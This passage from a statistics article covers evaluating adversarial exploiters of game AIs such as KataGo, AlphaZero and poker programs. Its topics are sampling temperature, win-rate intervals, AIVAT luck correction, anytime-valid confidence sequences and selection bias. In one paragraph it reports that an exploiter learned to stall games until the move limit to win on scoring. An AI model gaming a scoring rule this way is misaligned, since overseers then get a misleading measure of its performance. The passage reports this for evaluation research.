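where *τ* is called the temperature. If two moves have 300 and 200 visits, KataGo chooses the first 60% of the time at *τ* = 1, 69% at *τ* = 0.5 and 98.3% at *τ* = 0.1. Even at 0.1, a game with 100 such choices would depart from the most-visited moves at least once in 82% of cases.

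Sampling the victim's moves may weaken it, though, because it sometimes plays its second choice instead of its first. A win rate measured at a high temperature therefore doesn't carry over to the deterministic version, and the evaluator should use the temperature at which people run the victim. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested defenses for KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and found large gaps between win rates in training and in evaluation, which they closed by matching the settings more closely. In their final runs, the victim's temperature was 0.5 early in the game and 0.1 later.

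It is useful to compare the complete move lists and report the number of distinct games for each color. Repeated games are harmless if the programs make fresh random choices in every game, because even identical games are then independent observations of the win rate at those settings. But if only 40 of 1,000 games are distinct, the evaluator needs to find out whether the repeats came from fresh choices or from replaying the same openings.

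Even when all the games differ, the sample can be unrepresentative. Tseng and colleagues used a script that gave the victim more search once the exploiter won often enough. Unrepresentative samples inflated the estimated win rate, so the script raised the search too soon, and the researchers had to cut the victim's search from 1,024 visits per move to 256. They don't explain how the samples became skewed, but one common cause is counting games as they finish. If the exploiter's wins tend to be shorter than its losses, the first 100 games to finish will contain too many wins. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the games in advance and waiting for all of them to finish.

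Unfinished games also need a scoring rule. One exploiter trained by Tseng and colleagues learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit, where the software scored the board as it stood. They worried that it might stall in positions it would lose if play continued. When they began counting such games as losses, the share that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%, and a larger penalty reduced it to zero.

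### The attacks on AlphaZero and KataGo

Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing itself. Both versions ran 800 search simulations per move. One exploiter won about 20% of games against the standard version, and another won about 40% against a version with a different training target for its value network. The standard version was much weaker in direct play, winning only 23.25% of games against the other version.

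Scores of 20% and 40% give no positive lower bound on exploitability, because even a perfect player would score only 50% against a copy of itself. The exploiters improved when they trained first against AlphaZero with a single simulation and then with more, in steps up to 800. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90% with this method. Wang and colleagues read the same graph as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. If the exploiter played both colors equally often, the lower bound at 800 simulations is 40 percentage points on the first reading and 15 on the second.

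The AlphaZero results are averages over the last five updates of the exploiter's network, without game counts or confidence intervals for Go. About 80 games per victim would be enough to detect the difference between 20% and 40% with 80% power. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take more than ten times as many games.

The KataGo study is much easier to check because it gives game counts for its main results. The second exploiter uses the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The exploiter used 600 visits per move, and komi was 6.5. The table adds Clopper-Pearson intervals calculated from the published counts and percentages.

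| KataGo version | Visits per move | Exploiter's wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With passing restricted | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 99.6–100% |
| With passing restricted | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 94.3–96.9% |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 | 96.1–98.2% |
| Original | 1 million | 82% of 50 | 68.6–91.4% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% of 50 | 57.5–83.8% |
| Retrained on cyclic positions | 32 | 0 of 50 | 0–7.1% |
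| Retrained, against a retrained exploiter | 4,096 | 47% of 400 | 42.0–52.0% |
| Retrained, against a retrained exploiter | 100,000 | 17.5% of 40 | 7.3–32.8% |

More search clearly helps the original KataGo, since the intervals for 4,096 and 10 million visits don't overlap. The drop from 82% to 72% between 1 million and 10 million visits could easily be luck, because with 50 games each, the interval for the difference is 10 ± 16 points. Wang and colleagues also ran these two tests with 10 and 1,024 parallel search threads, and more threads tend to weaken play at a given number of visits.

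The exploiter's 0 wins in 50 games are also less reassuring than they look. With less search, the same retrained KataGo lost 119 of 2,050 games, or 5.8%. If the true rate were still 5.8% with 32 visits, the exploiter would win none of 50 games about 5% of the time.

A large sample can reveal a small difference in strength. Wang and colleagues describe the version of KataGo with restricted passing as about as strong as the original. Without search, it won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, and with 2,048 visits it won 461. The interval for the first result is 42.5–48.7%, which is entirely below 50%, so the restriction did make KataGo slightly weaker, though far too little to explain the exploiter's success.

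KataGo's developer kept adding positions from such attacks to its training, and Tseng and colleagues kept finding new exploiters. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits and 27% with 65,536. Another won 91% against the same network with 512 visits, but none of 200 games against the May 2024 network, which had been trained further. That result puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on its win rate against the newer network. But a newly trained exploiter won 75% of games against the May 2024 network with 4,096 visits and 56% with 65,536.

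Tseng and colleagues show 95% Clopper-Pearson bands in their graphs, but their summary table lists most of these win rates without game counts. The number of games matters most for results near 50%. With an observed win rate of 56%, it takes about 270 games for the 95% interval to exclude 50%.

The researchers also trained their own version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defense. Their final exploiter won 59% of games against it when it used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. The 42% gives no positive bound on exploitability, but it is evidence of a strange weakness. Wang and colleagues' original cyclic exploiter loses to human amateurs, and an ordinary player of that strength would have almost no chance against a superhuman program. The usual bound doesn't account for the exploiter's strength, because it is based on a comparison with a perfect player.

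### Removing luck from knockout matches

Counting wins discards a lot of information when a match contains many chance events. In a knockout poker match, players keep their chips from hand to hand until one has none left. Burch and colleagues analyzed 28 such matches between DeepStack and human players. Each side won 14, so counting wins gave an estimate of 0.5 ± 0.2 for DeepStack's win rate.

They then used AIVAT, which corrects for the luck of the cards and of a known player's choices. The value function now had to estimate DeepStack's chance of winning the match, and they used its share of the chips:

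DeepStack's chips/(DeepStack's chips + opponent's chips)

This is exactly right if both players break even on every hand on average. A player's expected number of chips then never changes. The match ends with the player holding either all the chips or none, so the chance of winning must equal the player's current share of the chips.

For example, suppose DeepStack has 12,000 of the 20,000 chips, and the players go all-in for the opponent's 8,000 with an 80% chance that DeepStack wins. Its share of the chips will be 100% if it wins and 4,000/20,000 = 20% if it loses, for an average of 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 20% = 84%. A loss therefore adds 84 − 20 = 64 percentage points to DeepStack's corrected result, and a win subtracts 100 − 84 = 16. The average correction is 0.2 × 64 − 0.8 × 16 = 0.

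With corrections like these throughout each match, the estimate became 0.59 ± 0.018. DeepStack was clearly ahead, although it had won only half the matches. Counting wins alone would have taken about 2,900 matches to reach the same precision. When one player is stronger, the chip share isn't the true chance of winning, but using it as a guess doesn't bias AIVAT as long as the evaluator fixes the guesses in advance.

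The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals don't apply after such a correction, because the results are no longer just 0 or 1 and can fall below 0 or above 1. The evaluator has to compute the interval from the standard deviation of the corrected results. With only 28 results, the multiplier from the *t* distribution is 2.05, compared with 1.96 from the normal distribution. If Burch and colleagues used the normal multiplier, switching to the *t* multiplier would widen their ±0.018 to about ±0.019.

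In principle, the same method could remove the noise from sampling moves in Go if the evaluator records the moves' probabilities. But KataGo's predictions would be a poor value function against the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% probability for most of a game it lost, often until one move before the capture. Predictions that barely change produce corrections close to zero, which remove almost no noise. The exploiter's predictions were less confident and changed more gradually, so they would probably work better.

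## Stopping a match early without losing validity

The confidence intervals so far assume that the evaluator decides how many hands to play before the match begins. An evaluator who wants to play fewer hands would rather watch the results and stop once the exploiter is clearly ahead. Ordinary 95% intervals become unreliable under this stopping rule. Confidence sequences and planned looks both allow early stopping, but their intervals are wider.

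### Why repeated checks break an ordinary interval

If an exploiter only breaks even, its 95% interval still excludes zero about 5% of the time at any single look. Every further look adds another chance of a false claim, and an evaluator who stops at the first favorable interval never sees the later results that might have brought it back to include zero.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the chance of at least one false claim for normally distributed results and equally spaced looks. It is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 53% with 1,000. With no limit on the number of looks it reaches 100%, so anyone willing to play long enough will find a significant result.

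Extending a match that just missed significance also counts as a second look. If an evaluator plans 5,000 hands and plays another 5,000 only when the first result isn't significant, the chance of a false claim is 8%.

In August 2026, Li and colleagues simulated the problem using 71,439 luck-corrected results from poker matches between language-model agents and GTO Wizard's near-perfect program. They shifted each match's results to average zero, then drew 2,000 simulated matches of 5,000 hands each from the pooled results. In each simulated match, they checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th on. The interval excluded zero at some point in 1,227 matches, or 61%. Half of these false claims came within the first 59 hands.

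Besides the number of looks, another cause is probably that the standard deviation has to be estimated. Pocock assumed it was known, but a poker evaluator has to estimate it from the hands played, and a few dozen hands without an all-in pot give a value that is far too small.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each hand, that are all correct together with a stated probability. Let μ be the exploiter's true average. An ordinary 95% interval satisfies

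for each *t*: P(the interval after *t* hands contains μ) ≥ 0.95

whereas a 95% confidence sequence satisfies

P(for every *t*, the interval after *t* hands contains μ) ≥ 0.95

In at least 95% of matches, every interval contains the true value, including the one at which the evaluator stops, whatever the reason for stopping. The evaluator can also continue past the planned end without losing this guarantee.

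*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) explains how to build such intervals with imaginary bets. Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a Go exploiter's win rate is only 50%. The evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets 40% of the current total on the exploiter in every game, at even odds. A win multiplies the total by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. If the true win rate is 50%, these factors average 1, so the bets are fair.

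If the bets are fair, a gambler who starts with one unit and cannot go into debt has at most a 1/40 chance of ever reaching 40 units. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 40 would finish with more than one unit on average, which is impossible with fair bets. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the betting goes on. The evaluator can therefore reject a 50% win rate as soon as the money reaches 40 units, with at most a 2.5% chance of rejecting it when it is true.

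If an exploiter's true win rate is 70%, the logarithm of the money grows on average by 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.082 per game. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) estimates the time to a decision by dividing the logarithm of the threshold by this growth rate, which here gives ln 40/0.082, or about 45 games.

To get an interval, the evaluator runs the same test for every possible average, betting in both directions, and keeps the averages the test hasn't rejected. Each direction has an error rate of 2.5%, for a total of 5%.

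### The exact version and its minimum width

Li and colleagues use two confidence sequences. The empirical-Bernstein version comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas and is exact for any number of hands, but the evaluator has to prove that no result can lie outside the range from −*B* to *B*. After rescaling the results to lie between 0 and 1, the evaluator chooses a bet λ before each hand, based only on earlier hands and never above ½. The half-width in the original units is

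2*B* × [ln(2/α) + Σ *v*ψ(λ)]/Σ λ

The sums run over the hands so far, and α is the error rate. For each hand, *v* is four times the squared difference between the rescaled result and an average of the earlier ones, and ψ(λ) = (−ln(1 − λ) − λ)/4 is the penalty for placing the bet. Noisier results make *v* larger, which widens the interval.

Even without any noise, the interval has a minimum width:

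1. Neither *v* nor ψ(λ) can be negative, so the numerator is at least ln(2/α).
2. No bet exceeds ½, so after *t* hands the denominator is at most *t*/2.
3. The fraction is therefore at least 2 ln(2/α)/*t*, and multiplying by 2*B* gives a minimum half-width of 4*B* ln(2/α)/*t*.

With stacks of 200 big blinds and α = 0.05, this is 4 × 200 × 3.689/*t*, or 2,951/*t* big blinds. Even if every hand has the same result, an interval of ±1 big blind takes at least 2,950 hands, and one of ±50 mbb/h takes at least 59,000. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also suggest a limit of ¾ on the bets, which would lower these minimums by a third.

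Variance reduction narrows the exact interval only until the interval reaches its minimum width. As a rough guide, Li and colleagues compare *B*, the bound on the results, with *s*²/*e*, where *s* is the standard deviation and *e* the desired half-width. With *B* = 200, *s* = 13 and *e* = 1 big blind, *s*²/*e* is 169, already below *B*, so correcting for luck can save few hands. With *e* = 0.05 big blinds (50 mbb/h), *s*²/*e* is 3,380, and a good correction could reduce the number of hands about 17-fold if the corrected results still had a bound of 200.

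The minimum width is much less limiting in Go and chess, where every score lies between 0 and 1. An interval of ±5 percentage points takes at least 148 games, fewer than the 385 an ordinary interval can require.

### The asymptotic version

The other confidence sequence needs no bound. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, derived it as a counterpart to the normal interval. It is centered on the ordinary mean, and its half-width is

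*s* √[2(*t*ρ² + 1)/(*t*²ρ²) × ln(√(*t*ρ² + 1)/α)]

Here *s* is the measured standard deviation, and ρ is a constant the evaluator chooses in advance to make the interval tightest near a given number of hands. Li and colleagues set ρ for 1,000 hands in most of their tests. The interval then extends 6.4 standard errors on each side of the mean after 30 hands, 4.2 after 100, 3.0 after 1,000 and 3.2 after 10,000, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. At 1,000 hands, matching the precision of an ordinary interval checked only once takes 2.4 times as many hands.

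"Asymptotic" means that the width approaches that of some exact confidence sequence as the number of hands grows. The theorem doesn't guarantee coverage after any particular number of hands, such as 30. It also assumes that extreme results aren't too common. Limited stacks satisfy this condition in theory, but they don't make small samples reliable.

### AV-AIVAT step by step

AV-AIVAT, short for anytime-valid AIVAT, combines confidence sequences with AIVAT's corrections for luck. The procedure is:

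1. Before the match, the evaluator fixes the error rate, the first hand at which the match may stop, the interval settings and a starting value function. The exact interval also needs a proven bound.
2. Before each card or action that AIVAT might correct for, the evaluator records the probabilities and decides whether to apply the correction.
3. After the hand, the evaluator corrects the chip result with the current value function.
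4. The evaluator updates the asymptotic interval and, if there is a proven bound, the exact one.
5. If the match continues, the evaluator may retrain the value function on all the hands so far. The new version applies from the next hand on.
6. At the end, the evaluator reports the intervals and publishes the data behind them.

The retraining in step 5 is the main change from ordinary AIVAT, which uses one fixed value function. Retraining is safe because the value function for hand 501 depends only on the first 500 hands. The cards and actions of hand 501 are still random when the function is chosen, so the corrections average zero by the usual proof, however the function was trained. Each corrected result then has expected value μ given everything that came before it. The results are no longer independent, but the confidence sequences don't require independence.

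This argument fails if the evaluator uses the current hand to set its guesses. In the High/Low game, an exploiter gets a High or Low card with equal chance and wins 1 chip per hand on average. Suppose the evaluator waits for the result, *X*, then sets its guess to *X* for the card that was dealt and to zero for the other card. The average guess before the deal is *X*/2, so the correction is *X*/2 − *X* = −*X*/2, and every corrected result is half the real one. The estimated average is 0.5 chips instead of 1. With more adjustable guesses, the error can be far larger. Kim and Sandholm tuned a value function until all 14 players in one match appeared to be winning.

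### Tests with known answers in Leduc

Li and colleagues tested the intervals on the same two unequal Leduc strategies that they used to study poor guesses. The more thoroughly trained strategy's true average, calculated exactly, was −0.0048 chips per hand. In 400 simulated matches of 4,000 hands, the asymptotic sequence excluded this value at some point in 15 matches (3.75%) using chip results and in 9 (2.25%) using corrected results, both within the permitted 5%. The exact sequence excluded it in two matches using chip results and in none using corrected results.

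The corrections cut the variance by a factor of 8.1. With the asymptotic version, they cut the number of hands needed for an interval of ±0.2 chips by almost as much, a factor of 7.9.

In the exact version, corrected results can exceed the 13 chips a player can win or lose in a hand of Leduc. Most of the guesses cancel when the corrections are added up, so at most four opponent actions can still shift the result, each by up to 26 chips. The proven bound is therefore 13 + 4 × 26 = 117 chips. After 4,000 hands, the interval's half-width was 0.435 chips, less than 1% above its minimum.

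Uncorrected chip results have a bound of only 13. With the bets that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend, the exact formula gives them a half-width of a little over 0.2 chips after 4,000 hands, about half that of the luck-corrected results. Correcting for luck therefore widened the exact interval here, even though it reduced the variance eightfold.

The experiment in which the value function learned the opponent's action frequencies also shows how many fewer hands are needed with such learning. The gap between updates doubled each time. The table shows the median number of hands before the asymptotic confidence interval narrowed to each half-width, over 100 sets of 8,192 hands.

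| Value function | Standard deviation (chips) | ±0.5 chips | ±0.2 chips | ±0.1 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chips won) | 3.97 | 607 | 3,760 | Over 8,192 |
| Fixed, random opponent assumed | 1.80 | 165 | 754 | 3,078 |
| Learned from past hands | 1.49 | 156 | 649 | 2,280 |
| Exact values | 1.40 | 119 | 473 | 1,786 |

Learning saved 5% of the hands at ±0.5 chips and 26% at ±0.1, because a longer match gives the value function more time to improve. Li and colleagues prove that the delay compared with a perfect value function becomes negligible in long matches if the guesses improve steadily. But their theorem depends on the worst guess, and therefore on the rarest positions. Even in Leduc, some positions are about a hundred times as common as others.

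### Results in no-limit hold'em

The 71,439 no-limit hands came from 15 matches of 4,028 to 5,000 hands each, and every hand had a chip result and an AIVAT result. Li and colleagues reshuffled each match 200 times and recorded when the interval first reached ±1 big blind.

AIVAT reduced variance by a median factor of 54. This cut the number of hands needed by a median factor of 74 with the asymptotic version, but only 1.37 with the empirical-Bernstein version. The minimum width implies a factor close to 1.37, since corrected results can't reach ±1 big blind before about 2,950 hands if *B* is 200, and chip results needed only about a third more hands than that.

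The factor of 74 depends heavily on the rule that no match could stop before hand 30. Corrected results took a median of 57 hands to reach ±0.5 big blinds, which implies a measured standard deviation of about 0.75 big blinds. At that value, the interval would already be narrower than ±1 at hand 30. The factor is therefore roughly 2,200 hands divided by the minimum of 30, and a minimum of 60 would have halved it.

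The measured standard deviation of 0.75 was also probably too low. All-in pots alone give the chip results a standard deviation of at least 11.5 big blinds across the whole data set. A 54-fold reduction in variance would lower that to about 1.6, twice the value measured at the typical stopping point. The largest corrected result was 154 big blinds, and a sample of 57 hands will usually contain no result close to that size.

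This probably explains why the asymptotic version produced too many errors. When Li and colleagues shifted each match's results to average zero and resampled them, the sequence wrongly excluded zero in 12.4% of the simulated matches with corrected results, instead of the nominal 5%. Their reported average of 7.1% is lower because it includes chip results, for which the rate works out at 1.8%. In the simulation with 2,000 matches, the asymptotic version produced false claims in 8.7% of matches of 1,000 hands and 10.4% of matches of 5,000, so most of the errors came early.

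This problem doesn't arise with better-behaved data. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which respondents chose at random between two options, and checked the results after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. The false positive rate stayed below 5% with anytime-valid tests but rose far above that with ordinary tests.

A poker evaluator can reduce the errors by waiting longer before first checking the results. If about one hand in 300 has an all-in pot, waiting for at least 3,000 hands would include about ten such pots. The evaluator can also resample hands from a pilot match and tighten the settings until the rate of false claims falls below 5%. Li and colleagues did this in Leduc, choosing among 18 combinations of settings using 400 simulated matches. In 400 new matches, the error rates were between 1.25% and 2%.

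There is no exact interval for corrected no-limit results yet, because nobody has proved a useful bound for them. The general bound is *B* + 2*KV*, where *B* is the chip limit of 200 big blinds, *K* the largest number of corrections in a hand and *V* the largest guess. With ten corrections and guesses of up to 200 big blinds, the bound would be 4,200 big blinds, and an interval of ±1 big blind would take at least 62,000 hands. Capping the guesses at 20 big blinds, which Li and colleagues did not test, would lower the bound to 600 without biasing the estimate, but it would leave more luck in the largest pots.

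An interval of ±1 big blind, or ±1,000 mbb/h, is also very coarse. The three agents that Li and colleagues highlighted in *PokerSkill* lost between 57 and 87 mbb/h, so such an interval couldn't show whether they were losing. It can still be enough to detect a large weakness. If an exploiter wins 3,300 mbb/h, as local best response did against Act1, the lower end of the interval is 2,300 mbb/h.

The asymptotic version can detect smaller differences if the match continues. Li and colleagues added a constant win to the zero-average results and let the sequence run for up to 5,000 hands. The sequence detected a win of 100 mbb/h in 81% of matches, after a median of 961 hands, and a win of 200 mbb/h in all matches, after a median of 173. These rates overstate how well it detects real wins, because the same settings produced false claims in 10% of matches with no true difference.

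### A few planned looks

Most evaluators play hands in large batches and have a budget, so they don't need an interval that stays valid after every hand of an endless match. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes three common ways to plan a fixed number of looks at the data. Pocock's method uses the same stricter-than-usual threshold at every look. Peto's method requires very strong evidence at the early looks and applies the usual threshold at the last. O'Brien and Fleming's method starts even stricter and relaxes gradually.

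In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) offer a compromise for evaluators who want to check continuously up to a deadline. Their intervals are valid between a chosen first look and a chosen last one, so they need not be wider to cover hands that the evaluator will never play. Like the asymptotic sequence, these intervals rely on large samples.

The table shows how many standard errors the mean must be from zero to stop the match at each of five equally spaced looks, with an overall error rate of 5%. The last two methods also allow checks at other times. The asymptotic sequence uses a ρ set for the full length of the match.

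| Method | 20% of hands | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Peto | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 1.96 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |
| Confidence horizon, linear version | 5.01 | 3.54 | 2.89 | 2.51 | 2.24 |
| Asymptotic confidence sequence | 3.53 | 3.20 | 3.10 | 3.06 | 3.04 |

With AIVAT and a standard deviation of 4.05 big blinds, a single ordinary interval of ±50 mbb/h takes about 25,000 hands. If the match runs to its last look, the same precision takes 27,000 hands with O'Brien–Fleming, 33,000 with the linear confidence horizon, 38,000 with Pocock and 61,000 with the asymptotic sequence. O'Brien–Fleming can still detect a large weakness early, despite its strict early thresholds. After 5,000 hands the standard error is 57 mbb/h, so any observed win rate above about 260 mbb/h would end the match at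 the first look.

O'Brien–Fleming looks are therefore usually the better choice for a match with a fixed budget. A confidence sequence is more useful for a public leaderboard that keeps adding hands, or when the evaluator doesn't know in advance how long the match will last.

The evaluator has to choose the number of looks before the match. If the batches turn out uneven, alpha spending adjusts the thresholds to the share of hands completed. With duplicate deals or multi-hand episodes, each look should come after a complete pair or episode.

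Planned looks can also end a hopeless match. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) applied rules for stopping on success or failure to about 2,000 past experiments at Meta, and cut their average length from 14 days to 8. The final threshold is the same as for a single look, because stopping failures early offsets the extra chances of a false success. Someone who ignores a signal to give up and keeps collecting data therefore loses the guarantee against excess false positives. Ciolino and colleagues note that stopping only for failure doesn't increase false positives, so an evaluator can abandon a weak exploiter without losing that guarantee. Stopping this way does increase the chance of missing a real weakness.

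### The estimate after an early stop

Stopping at the first significant result exaggerates the exploiter's average winnings, even when the interval is valid. Suppose the true win is 100 mbb/h and the corrected standard deviation is 4 big blinds. After 400 hands, the standard error is 200 mbb/h, and the asymptotic sequence lies entirely above zero only if the observed mean is above about 640 mbb/h. If the match stops there with a significant win, the observed mean is at least six times the true value. The evaluator should therefore base the claim on the lower end of the interval.

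Stopping once the interval is narrow enough, wherever it is centered, avoids most of this bias. According to *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024), this rule needs about as many observations, on average, as a fixed design planned with the standard deviation already known. A poker match still needs a generous minimum number of hands, because otherwise it could stop just before an exploiter's first rare, large loss.

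### What others need to recheck the result

A confidence sequence lets other people check an early stop without playing new games. In the simulation with 61% false claims, Li and colleagues recalculated the intervals at the 1,227 points where the ordinary interval had excluded zero. The asymptotic sequence still contained zero at 1,226 of them. The empirical-Bernstein sequence contained zero at all of them, but its bounds came from the simulated results and weren't proven.

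They recommend publishing:

- every corrected result up to the stop, in order and with its units, and preferably the chip results too, with missing or invalid hands marked
- the stopping rule, the first permitted look, the hand at which the match stopped and whether it ran out of budget first
- the type of interval, its error rate and all its constants, including ρ or the limit on the bets
- the bound, if there is one, and whether it comes from the rules or from the observed results
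- the source of the value function, the times of any updates and evidence that each version used only earlier hands
- the recorded action probabilities and the decisions about which corrections to apply
- the random seeds, the code version and any departures from the original plan

With this record, a reader can recompute the interval at the stopping point and check whether the evaluator followed the rule. To detect a wrong action probability or a value function that used the current hand, the reader needs the hand histories and the saved versions of the function as well as the corrected results. The interval covers only one exploiter, so an evaluator who monitors several at once needs a further correction.

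## Reporting the best of many exploiters

Evaluators usually train many exploiters and report the one with the highest winnings, which has probably also been lucky in its test games. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that the usual 95% interval is valid for an exploiter chosen before the games, but not for one chosen because it won the most.

### The size of the bias

Suppose a victim plays perfectly, and 20 exploiters all break even against it in the long run. Each plays 10,000 hands of no-limit hold'em with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, so the standard error of each one's average winnings is 13/√10,000 = 0.13 big blinds per hand, or 130 mbb/h.

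If *K* exploiters have the same true average μ, and their estimates are independent and normal with standard error *s*, the highest estimate is on average

μ + *s* × *g*(*K*)

where *g*(*K*) is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. One draw falls below *x* with probability Φ(*x*), so all *K* do with probability Φ(*x*)^*K*. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and therefore

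*g*(*K*) = ∫ *x* *K* Φ(*x*)^(*K*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*

where φ is the density of the normal distribution. For 20 exploiters *g* is 1.87, so the best one appears to win 1.87 × 130 = 243 mbb/h from a victim that nobody can beat.

Each exploiter's 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above zero. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. The table shows how the errors grow, assuming a corrected standard deviation of 4.05 big blinds for the AIVAT column.

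| Exploiters | *g*(*K*) | Bias in chips (mbb/h) | Bias with AIVAT (mbb/h) | Chance of a false exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 151 | 47 | 12% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 200 | 62 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 243 | 76 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 326 | 102 | 92% |

AIVAT reduces the bias but not the chance of a false exploit, because it shrinks the bias and the confidence interval by the same factor. Playing more hands shrinks the bias slowly. With AIVAT, each of 20 exploiters would have to play about 570,000 hands to get the bias below 10 mbb/h.

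Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this problem for decisions in general. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *A* be the exploiter with the highest estimate and *B* the one with the highest true average. Then

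estimate(*A*) − true(*A*) ≥ estimate(*A*) − true(*B*) ≥ estimate(*B*) − true(*B*)

The first inequality holds because *B* truly wins at least as much as *A*, and the second because *A* has the highest estimate. The last expression averages zero, so the first expression averages at least zero. The proof doesn't assume normal distributions or independent estimates.

### Unequal exploiters and shared luck

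The bias shrinks if one exploiter is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Their correction to the paper (2007) gives the bias as 0.85 standard errors when the options are equal, 0.54 when neighboring options are one standard error apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three.

They had originally published much lower figures, 0.22 for one standard error and 0.05 for two. Those figures match the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the best option, rather than that of the chosen one. For exploiters, the corrected figures show how far the report overstates the chosen exploiter's winnings. The smaller figures are the relevant ones for a lower bound on exploitability, because the victim's exploitability is at least the best exploiter's true winnings, whichever exploiter the evaluator picked. *A Selection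 Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that differences between the candidates can only reduce this smaller excess.

Playing the same decks with every exploiter also reduces the bias. If every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because luck that all the exploiters share doesn't change which one scores highest. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the bias from 243 mbb/h to 203.

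Picking the best exploiter is less reliable when some estimates are noisier than others. An exploiter that makes huge bets or has played fewer hands has a larger standard error, so it is more likely to have the highest estimate by luck. Ranking exploiters by the lower ends of their confidence intervals reduces this advantage, although the selected exploiter's estimate can still be biased.

### Checkpoints, settings and restarts

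The true number of candidates is often larger than the number of exploiters in the final comparison, because every version that the evaluator would have reported if it had scored highest counts as a candidate.

Checkpoints, the saved versions of one exploiter, are the easiest candidates to overlook. Suppose an exploiter's true win rate stays at 50% throughout training, and the evaluator tests 100 checkpoints on 100 games each. The standard error is 5 percentage points, so the best checkpoint will win about 50 + 2.51 × 5 = 62.5% of its test games. Neighboring checkpoints may play almost identically, but their sampling errors are independent if each plays new games. This example is close to the worst case for overestimation, in which all candidates are equally good.

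*VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon, defines exploitability as the highest win rate that an exploiter reaches during a long training run. If that rate is below 100%, the paper suggests running more trials to tighten the lower bound. More trials may well produce a stronger exploiter, but they also make it more likely that some checkpoint scores well by luck. With ten training runs like the one above, the best of 1,000 checkpoints would appear to win about 66% of games without any real improvement.

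Keeping whichever training settings score best has the same effect. Timbers and colleagues ran repeated searches over settings for their exploiters in small games such as Leduc poker, changing one setting at a time. They lacked the resources to do this against AlphaZero, so apart from fixing bugs, they reported the first run in each game. Their Go and chess results therefore involve little selection, although bug fixing can introduce some because people tend to look for bugs when an exploiter does badly.

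Each random seed or restart counts as another exploiter, so an evaluator who abandons five failed training runs and reports the sixth has tried six exploiters. Selection can also bias the result in the other direction. If a developer tests many versions of the victim and publishes the one that lost the least, that version's measured exploitability will probably be too low.

### New games for the chosen exploiter

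Fresh evaluation removes the bias from choosing the exploiter, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how many candidates there were. After picking an exploiter by any method, the evaluator freezes both agents, decides how many new hands to play and reports only those hands. The lower end of the new interval, *L*, is a valid lower bound on exploitability for the following reasons:

1. The new hands played no part in the choice. Whichever exploiter *e* the evaluator chose, they are an ordinary sample of its true average winnings, *u*(*e*, *x*), against victim *x*.
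2. *L* is therefore at most *u*(*e*, *x*) with probability 97.5%. This is true for every exploiter the evaluator might have chosen, so it is also true overall.
3. With alternating seats, no legal exploiter's true average can exceed the victim's exploitability.
4. *L* is therefore at most the exploitability with probability at least 97.5%.

A poor choice of exploiter makes the bound looser but still valid. In the example with 20 break-even exploiters, the apparent win of 243 mbb/h would fall to zero on average in the new games, and the chance of a false exploit would fall from 40% to 2.5%.

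The evaluator must not add the old hands back in, because they would bring back some of the selection bias. With AIVAT, the estimate for the best of the 20 exploiters has a bias of 76 mbb/h over its first 10,000 hands. Combining those hands with 25,000 new ones would leave a bias of 76 × 10,000/35,000, or about 22 mbb/h. Retesting several exploiters and reporting the best new result would also reintroduce selection bias. To allow up to *m* retests, the evaluator can divide the 2.5% error rate by *m*.

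With AIVAT, an interval of ±50 mbb/h requires about 25,000 new hands, which would cost between $1,750 and $7,500 if a language model played them. For ordinary poker programs, the cost is usually trivial compared with that of training the exploiter.

Researchers in other fields often can't collect new data, so they use half of what they have to choose the best option and the other half to estimate its value. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, simulated this for a trial of job training at 13 sites in the United States. Using only half the data to choose a site led to worse choices, which reduced the average benefit at the chosen site by 26%. An evaluator who can play more hands avoids this loss by choosing an exploiter with all the old hands and estimating its winnings with new ones.

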